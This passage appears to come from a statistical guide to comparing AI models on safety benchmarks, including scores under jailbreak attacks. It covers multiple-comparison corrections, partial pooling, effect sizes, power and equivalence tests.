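| Intellectual property | 85.9 | 77.3 | −8.6 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 85.9 | 84.0 | −2.0 |
| Hate | 82.3 | 78.2 | −4.1 |
| Privacy | 82.3 | 79.4 | −2.9 |
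| Sexual content | 79.7 | 82.3 | +2.6 |
| All hazards | 88.9 | 81.4 | −7.6 |

Scores fell by 7.6 points overall, but by about twice as much on violent crimes and weapons, the two hazards with the highest scores on plain prompts. Sexual content moved the other way, from the lowest score to slightly above average.

That 2.6-point increase is not reliable evidence that jailbreaks make models safer on sexual content, because it is smaller than the standard error of the plain score. The plain score is based on 192 responses (24 prompts to eight models), which gives a standard error of about 2.9 points even if the responses were independent. For violent crimes, only three of the 192 plain responses were unsafe, so the 15-point loss is much harder to attribute to chance.

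The judge adds another uncertainty, because it flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in a human-labelled sample as unsafe. That rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, since it would produce far more flags than the 18.65% observed under attack, even if every response were safe. The benchmark's actual false-alarm rate is unknown, and Maple and colleagues warn that it may vary between hazards. The judge's criteria also differ between hazards. For privacy and sexual content, it considers only whether a response supplies the harmful content, while for the other nine hazards it also counts a response as unsafe if it treats the harm as acceptable.

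The overall average also combines very different models. The three smaller systems lost about 21 points on average. The average loss across all eight was 7.6 points, so the five larger ones must have lost almost nothing on average. Three of those five scored higher under attack.

### When a single score is useful

People who choose between models eventually have to rank them, and a table of scores for eleven hazards doesn't provide a ranking. If they don't state weights, they will still apply some, perhaps by reacting to whichever column looks most alarming. Fixing the weights before seeing the scores opens the choice to criticism and prevents anyone from adjusting them to favour a preferred model.

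A single score works best when categories tend to agree. The Aymara average separates Claude Haiku 3.5 from Command R, and averaging over ten categories reduces the noise that comes from having only 20 to 25 prompts in each. For broad comparisons like this, the score should appear with its weights, an interval and a list of any missing categories. Grades can also discourage readers from overinterpreting small gaps. AILuminate, for example, gives eight systems the same grade, "Good", without ranking them.

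A buyer can combine an average with a minimum score for each category that matters to them. With a minimum of 90 on weapons, model X would fail despite its higher plain average. The buyer should compare the lower end of each category's interval with the minimum, because a score based on 50 prompts can pass by luck. They should also test the model in the scaffold they plan to use.

Gringras proposes a scorecard that omits the composite score and shows a safety score for every combination of benchmark and configuration. Next to each score is the number of requests it takes for a scaffold to cause one additional unsafe response. For map-reduce this number is 14 overall, 5 on TruthfulQA and 12 on BBQ, so it is also more informative for each benchmark than as an average.

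Tracking safety over time requires the most consistency. The average loss under jailbreaks was 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.6 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues caution against reading this as an improvement in safety, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge had all changed. Running several of the old models on the new version, with the new judge, would show how much of the difference comes from the benchmark itself.

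## Which models differ, in which categories, and by enough to matter?

A significant F for models means the models are not all equally safe. Someone choosing between them also needs to know which ones differ, on which harms, and whether the difference is large enough to affect the choice.

### From a significant F to named differences

How an analyst gets from F to named models depends on the question:

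- Comparing the averages of two models suits a buyer who cares about the whole range of harms, especially if the interaction is small.
- Comparing two models within a category suits a buyer who cares about one harm, or a table with a large interaction.
- A *contrast* tests one specific idea. It is a weighted sum of cells whose weights add up to zero.

With 20 models and ten categories, the Aymara evaluation allows 190 comparisons of average scores and 1,900 comparisons within categories. If no models differed, testing at the 5% level would produce about 95 false alarms among the 1,900. Testing whether the gap between two models changes from one category to another adds 190 × 45, or 8,550, tests, which would produce nearly 430 false alarms if no gaps changed.

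Planning a contrast in advance avoids most of this. Suppose the evaluators in the crossing table had suspected from the start that model A's developer trained it on violence and fraud but neglected privacy. A's lead over C is 16 points on violence, 28 on fraud and −8 on privacy, so the contrast is

$$\frac{16+28}{2}-(-8) = 30$$

The contrast for model A's weakness on privacy has a standard error of 7.1 points, which gives z = 4.2. If the evaluators had thought of this contrast only after seeing the table, they would need a stricter threshold, because they could have picked any pattern that stood out. Scheffé's method allows for every possible contrast, and here it raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to about 3.1, which is still below 4.2.

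Gringras also planned to test only three of the six possible pairs of configurations, the ones that compare a scaffold with direct prompting. He first ran an overall test, which rejected the hypothesis that all four configurations have the same safety rate (chi-squared of 262.3 on 3 degrees of freedom).

F can be significant even when no pair of means differs significantly, because it combines all the differences and many small ones can add up. This happened in Contreras's one-way analysis of models.

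### Holm's procedure and the false discovery rate

Tukey's HSD compares all the pairs in one set of means. Other procedures work on p-values from any mix of tests. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares each p-value with the result.

Suppose evaluators compare four models on fraud, which makes six pairs, and sort the six p-values from smallest to largest:

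| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.05/6 = 0.0083 | 1 × 0.05/6 = 0.0083 | Both |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | 2 × 0.05/6 = 0.0167 | Both |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | 3 × 0.05/6 = 0.0250 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | 4 × 0.05/6 = 0.0333 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | 5 × 0.05/6 = 0.0417 | Neither |
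| 6 | 0.300 | 0.05/1 = 0.0500 | 6 × 0.05/6 = 0.0500 | Neither |

Without a correction, five of the six pairs would be significant. With Bonferroni's, only the first would be.

Sture Holm's 1979 procedure starts with the smallest p-value, which has to be at or below 0.05/6. If it is, the next smallest has to be at or below 0.05/5, and so on, until one fails. That p-value and all larger ones are not significant. Here 0.002 and 0.009 pass, and 0.027 fails. Holm's procedure keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, as Bonferroni's correction does, and it never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni's.

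Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's 1995 procedure checks the p-values from largest to smallest until it finds one that is at or below its own threshold. That p-value and every smaller one count as significant. In this list, 0.300 and 0.046 are above their thresholds, but 0.031 is not, so it counts as significant. The next value, 0.027, also counts because it is smaller, even though it exceeds its own threshold.

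This procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, the share of significant results that are false alarms, which should average no more than 5%. If it found 200 significant gaps among 1,900, up to about ten of them could be false. That is acceptable for someone deciding which gaps to study further. A company that will publicly call a competitor's model less safe should prefer Holm's guarantee. (The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively correlated, which comparisons sharing a model do not fully satisfy.)

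Software usually prints *adjusted* p-values, which the reader can compare directly with 0.05. For Holm's procedure, it multiplies the sorted p-values by 6, 5, 4 and so on, but never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. The third value in the example becomes 4 × 0.027 = 0.108. The fourth would be 3 × 0.031 = 0.093, so the software raises it to 0.108, and does the same with the fifth.

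The same rule explains why all three non-significant gaps between neighbours in Chandrahas's reanalysis of nine models have the same adjusted p-value, 0.065. Ordinary tests on the published accuracies give uncorrected p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 for these gaps. The smallest p-value narrowly missed its Holm threshold of 0.05/3, so the other two gaps were also non-significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would have called all 36 gaps significant, so the number of differences counted as significant depends on which kind of error the reader wants to avoid.

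### Two ways of reporting many tests

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, gave 250 adversarial prompts to each of seven open models. A judge rated 17.2% to 62.0% of responses as at least partly harmful, depending on the model. They report that 14 of the 21 pairs of models differ significantly, and say they did not correct for multiple comparisons because the evaluation was exploratory.

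The paper reports every model's rate, so readers can correct for multiple comparisons themselves. Tests of two proportions reproduce the 14 significant pairs. Thirteen remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and nine after Holm's. Chance alone would produce about one significant pair out of 21, so most of the 14 are probably real. The six that involve Mistral-7B, the model with the 62% rate, remain significant under any correction. The doubtful pairs are between models with mid-range rates, such as Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B (26.0% and 18.4%, p = 0.04).

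Corrections of this kind do not protect against a faulty judge. Under the first judge, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful rate of 18.4% and Llama-3-8B had a rate of 17.2% (p = 0.73). Under a second judge, which looked for typical refusal phrases, the rates were 40.8% and 16.8%, a gap nearly six times its standard error. Niloy and Rahaman traced the discrepancy to defects in the phrase list, which missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. No human has validated the first judge either.

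*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* compares OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant on the ChatGPT website with the same model accessed through the API, the interface for programs. The study used 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, with and without web search, and repeated each three times.

The paper specifies its *family*, the set of tests that share a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The family covers disagreement between responses, consistency across runs, similarity of wording, citation rates, and the effects of access method, web search and their interaction on accuracy. The paper excludes analyses of a single benchmark from the family, labels them exploratory and gives their raw p-values.

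A reader can therefore tell how well each result is protected against false positives. The effect of access method on consistency was not significant after correction (p = 0.071), but the paper relies on two uncorrected results (p = 0.031 and p = 0.008) to argue that access method has a stable effect on consistency in SafetyBench. Defining a family of tests helps only if the main conclusions come from tests in it. A sensible family includes every test whose result could have been reported as a main finding, even if it wasn't.

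### Significant on one benchmark but not on another

With web search off, the website's answers were less accurate than the API's on both benchmarks:

| | SafetyBench | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| API accuracy | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| Website accuracy | 85.9% | 79.1% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Odds ratio, website to API | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Raw p-value | 0.025 | 0.062 |

The paper reports that access method was a significant predictor only on SafetyBench, but the accuracy gap in percentage points is slightly larger on BBQ. The results therefore don't show that the website loses accuracy only on safety questions and not on questions about stereotypes.

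The right test compares the two effects directly. They are −0.63 and −0.42 in log-odds, with standard errors of 0.29 and 0.22 calculated from the published intervals. The difference between them is 0.22, with a standard error of 0.36 (p = 0.54), so the data give little evidence that access method matters more on one benchmark than on the other.

Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described this mistake in 2006. Their objection goes beyond the familiar complaint that the 0.05 threshold is arbitrary, because two p-values can be far apart even when the results behind them don't clearly differ. A 2019 post on Gelman's blog, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, gives the example of p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which most readers would call strong evidence and no evidence. The corresponding z-values are 2.8 and 1.3. If they come from two experiments of the same size, the difference of 1.5 has a standard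 error of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, so chance could easily produce it.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* tests the interaction between web search and access method, and finds that turning web search on reduced accuracy more for the API than for the website (corrected p = 0.009).

### Partial pooling

Corrections such as Holm's don't change the estimated gaps, but they require stronger evidence before a gap counts as statistically significant. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, recommend changing the estimates instead. They use a *hierarchical* (or multilevel) model, which treats the true gaps as draws from a common distribution and moves each estimate towards the centre of that distribution. This is called *partial pooling*.

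Let $d$ be the observed gap between two models in one category and $s$ its standard error. If the true gaps vary between categories with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the pooled estimate is

$$\hat d = \frac{\tau^2 d + s^2 \mu}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Partial pooling gives $\mu$ more weight when the observed gap is noisier. In the Aymara evaluation, the interaction variance was about 106 squared points per cell and the chance variance about 60. A gap is the difference between two cells, so these variances double, making $\tau^2$ about 212 and $s^2$ about 120. Suppose two models have equal averages but differ by 25 points in one category. Without pooling, that gap is 2.3 times its standard error and statistically significant. Partial pooling reduces it to 16 points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 33, which includes zero.

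If the models' strengths hardly varied between categories, with an interaction variance of 10 instead of 106, the same 25 points would shrink to less than 4. The method therefore shrinks differences most when real ones are rare, which is also when most of the differences a search finds would be false alarms. Gelman and colleagues argue that this shrinkage can make the problem of multiple comparisons disappear entirely.

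Identifying which models differ by enough to matter, and in which categories, depends on pooling the right quantities. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) states that when several algorithms are compared, the parameters under comparison must themselves come from a common distribution. It also describes the question of multiple Bayesian comparisons as still unclear.

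*Generics in science communication* (2026) made no correction for multiple comparisons, partly because its mixed models had random effects for participants and for the conclusions they judged. Those random effects shrink the estimates for individual participants and conclusions but not the differences between fixed groups, so they don't protect comparisons of those groups from false positives. (The study also cites its preregistered analyses, which are a better reason.) Similarly, in a safety evaluation, a random intercept for each prompt does not shrink the differences between language models, so an analyst who wants to skip the correction must also make the model effects, or the model-by-category interactions, random.

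### How large is the difference?

*Abandon Statistical Significance* (McShane, Gal and colleagues, 2017) proposes dropping significance thresholds altogether. Decisions to deploy a model still need some threshold, but a p-value is a poor one because it depends on both the size of a difference and the number of prompts. Analysts should report the size separately, and how large it looks will depend on the measure they choose.

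The loss under map-reduce in Gringras's study is an example. The pooled safety score fell from 75.9 with direct prompting to 68.6, which an analyst can describe in several ways:

| Measure | Map-reduce against direct prompting |
|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | −7.3 |
| Relative change in safe responses | 10% fewer |
| Relative change in unsafe responses | 30% more |
| Adjusted odds ratio for a safe response | 0.64 |
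| Share of variance explained by all scaffolds | 0.5% |

An odds ratio of 0.64 means that the odds of a safe response are 36% lower, not that there are 36% fewer safe responses, and it is hard to convert back into percentages. Multiplying the odds at a score of 75.9% by 0.64 gives a score of 66.8%, a fall of 9.1 points, while the raw totals show a fall of 7.3 points. The two results differ because the regression compares responses from the same model on the same benchmark, and the raw totals do not.

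Shares of variance are the hardest of these figures to compare between studies. In the Aymara table, differences between the 20 models account for 15% of the total sum of squares, which is called *eta-squared* ($\eta^2$). Chance would give the models some share even if they were identical. *Omega-squared* subtracts that expected amount and gives 13% for the same models. *Partial* eta-squared leaves the category differences out of the total and gives 42%. In Gringras's study, models explain only 1.5%, but that analysis used single safe/unsafe labels, while each Aymara cell averages 20 to 25 of them. The difference between 15% and 1.5% is therefore almost no evidence of which set of models differs more.

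### The smallest difference a test can detect

*Power* is the probability that a test will find a difference of a given size if it exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. For two models with scores near $p$, tested on separate sets of $n$ prompts, the smallest difference that a test can detect with that power is about

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 25 prompts and scores near 80%, $\delta$ is 2.8 × 11.3, or about 32 percentage points. More prompts help, and so do shared prompts, while correcting for many comparisons raises the requirement:

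| Prompts per model | Separate prompts | Same prompts, labels correlated at 0.5 | Separate prompts, Bonferroni correction for 190 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 22 | 51 |
| 100 | 16 | 11 | 25 |
| 250 | 10 | 7 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 3.5 | 8 |

These figures use the variance at 80% for both models. A much lower score has a higher variance, and allowing for that raises the first entry to about 38 points, or 80 against 42. A model can score at most 20 points above 80. If one model has a true score of 80 and another is perfect, an ordinary test with 25 prompts each detects the difference about 77% of the time. An exact McNemar test detects it only 38% of the time, because it needs at least six disagreements to reach significance when one model is always safe.

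Significant differences in small categories also tend to be overestimates. With 25 separate prompts per model and scores near 80%, a gap between two models has to be at least 22 points to be significant. If the true gap is 10 points, the test will detect it about one time in seven, and when it does, the reported gap will be more than twice the true one. A table that highlights only the significant cells will therefore highlight many overestimates.

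Gringras calculated that 500 prompts would be enough to detect a drop of about 5.8 points from a score of 90 for one model on one benchmark. He calls this estimate pessimistic because it ignores that every configuration answered the same prompts.

The power calculation in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* is too optimistic for two separate samples. It aimed to detect a *Cohen's h* of 0.2, where

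$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

and arrived at a minimum of 197 questions. That is the number needed to compare one score with a known value. Comparing two independent scores takes 393 questions for each. The study's shared questions and repeated runs make up for some of the shortfall, and the paper says that 197 does not guarantee power for every comparison. But for scores between 80% and 90%, an h of 0.2 is a gap of about 7 to 8.5 points, and with web search off the gaps between the website and the API were below 3. Failing to reach significance on BBQ was therefore a likely outcome even if the gap is real.

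### Showing that two scores are close enough

A difference may be non-significant because it is small or because the test was too weak to detect it. An *equivalence test* can distinguish these cases. In the two one-sided tests (TOST) method, the analyst first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then tries to reject two hypotheses: that the true difference is below minus the margin, and that it is above plus the margin. Rejecting both at the 0.05 level is equivalent to the 90% confidence interval lying entirely between those two limits.

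Before collecting data, Gringras set an equivalence margin of ±2 points, the smallest difference he thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. The multi-agent scaffold changed the pooled safety score by −0.8 points (corrected p = 0.017, 90% interval −1.4 to −0.3). This effect is both statistically significant and equivalent to zero within the margin, which is possible because a test on tens of thousands of responses can detect a difference too small to matter. ReAct gave almost the same result.

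The equivalence is more robust than the small effects. If the analysis does not account for the configurations sharing prompts, neither effect is significant at the 0.05 level, but both 90% intervals stay inside the margin. Both effects also lose significance when Claude Opus 4.6 is left out. The equivalence does depend on the choice of margin, and with a margin of 1 point, neither scaffold would count as equivalent to direct prompting.

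Equivalence on average does not mean equivalence on each benchmark. With 90% intervals added, the changes by benchmark, in percentage points, are:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | **−0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3)** | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| TruthfulQA | **0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3)** | 4.1 (3.2 to 5.1) | −19.3 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| Sycophancy | **0.3 (−1.1 to 1.7)** | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 0.2 (−1.5 to 2.1) |
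| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | **−0.5 (−1.2 to 0.3)** | 6.7 (5.0 to 8.4) |

Only the four changes in bold are equivalent to zero within 2 points. Six others lie wholly outside that margin, including the multi-agent scaffold's loss on BBQ and its gain on TruthfulQA, which largely cancel out in the pooled figure of −0.8. The scaffold's gain on sycophancy is clearly above zero but may be smaller or larger than 2 points.

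The effect of map-reduce on sycophancy is neither significantly different from zero nor equivalent to zero, because its interval includes zero but extends just past the upper margin, to 2.07. P-values alone would not distinguish it from the four equivalent results. With a slightly larger sample, it might have been equivalent too, but it is an average over five models that includes a 17-point loss for Opus and a 19-point gain for Llama 4.

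Models can also differ even when their average shows equivalence. Across all benchmarks, the multi-agent scaffold lowered the scores of GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 by 3.9 points each and raised Llama 4's by 3.8. A company that uses one of these models needs the figure for that model, with its own interval.

A fixed margin also means different things at different scores, as Gringras points out. A drop from 70 to 68 raises the unsafe rate from 30% to 32%, but a drop from 98 to 96 doubles it from 2% to 4%. For very safe models, evaluators may want to set the margin as a ratio of unsafe rates instead.

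Few safety tables have enough prompts to show equivalence. If two models both have a true score of 80, showing with 80% power that they are within 2 points of each other takes about 6,900 separate prompts per model, or about half that if they share prompts and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. With 25 separate prompts per model, the 90% interval for the difference extends about 19 points either way, even when the observed scores are identical. The Aymara scores neither establish an order among the six highest-scoring models nor show that they are equally safe. The largest gap among them is 3.1 points, with a 90% interval from about −6 to 13 when generalized to harms like those tested.
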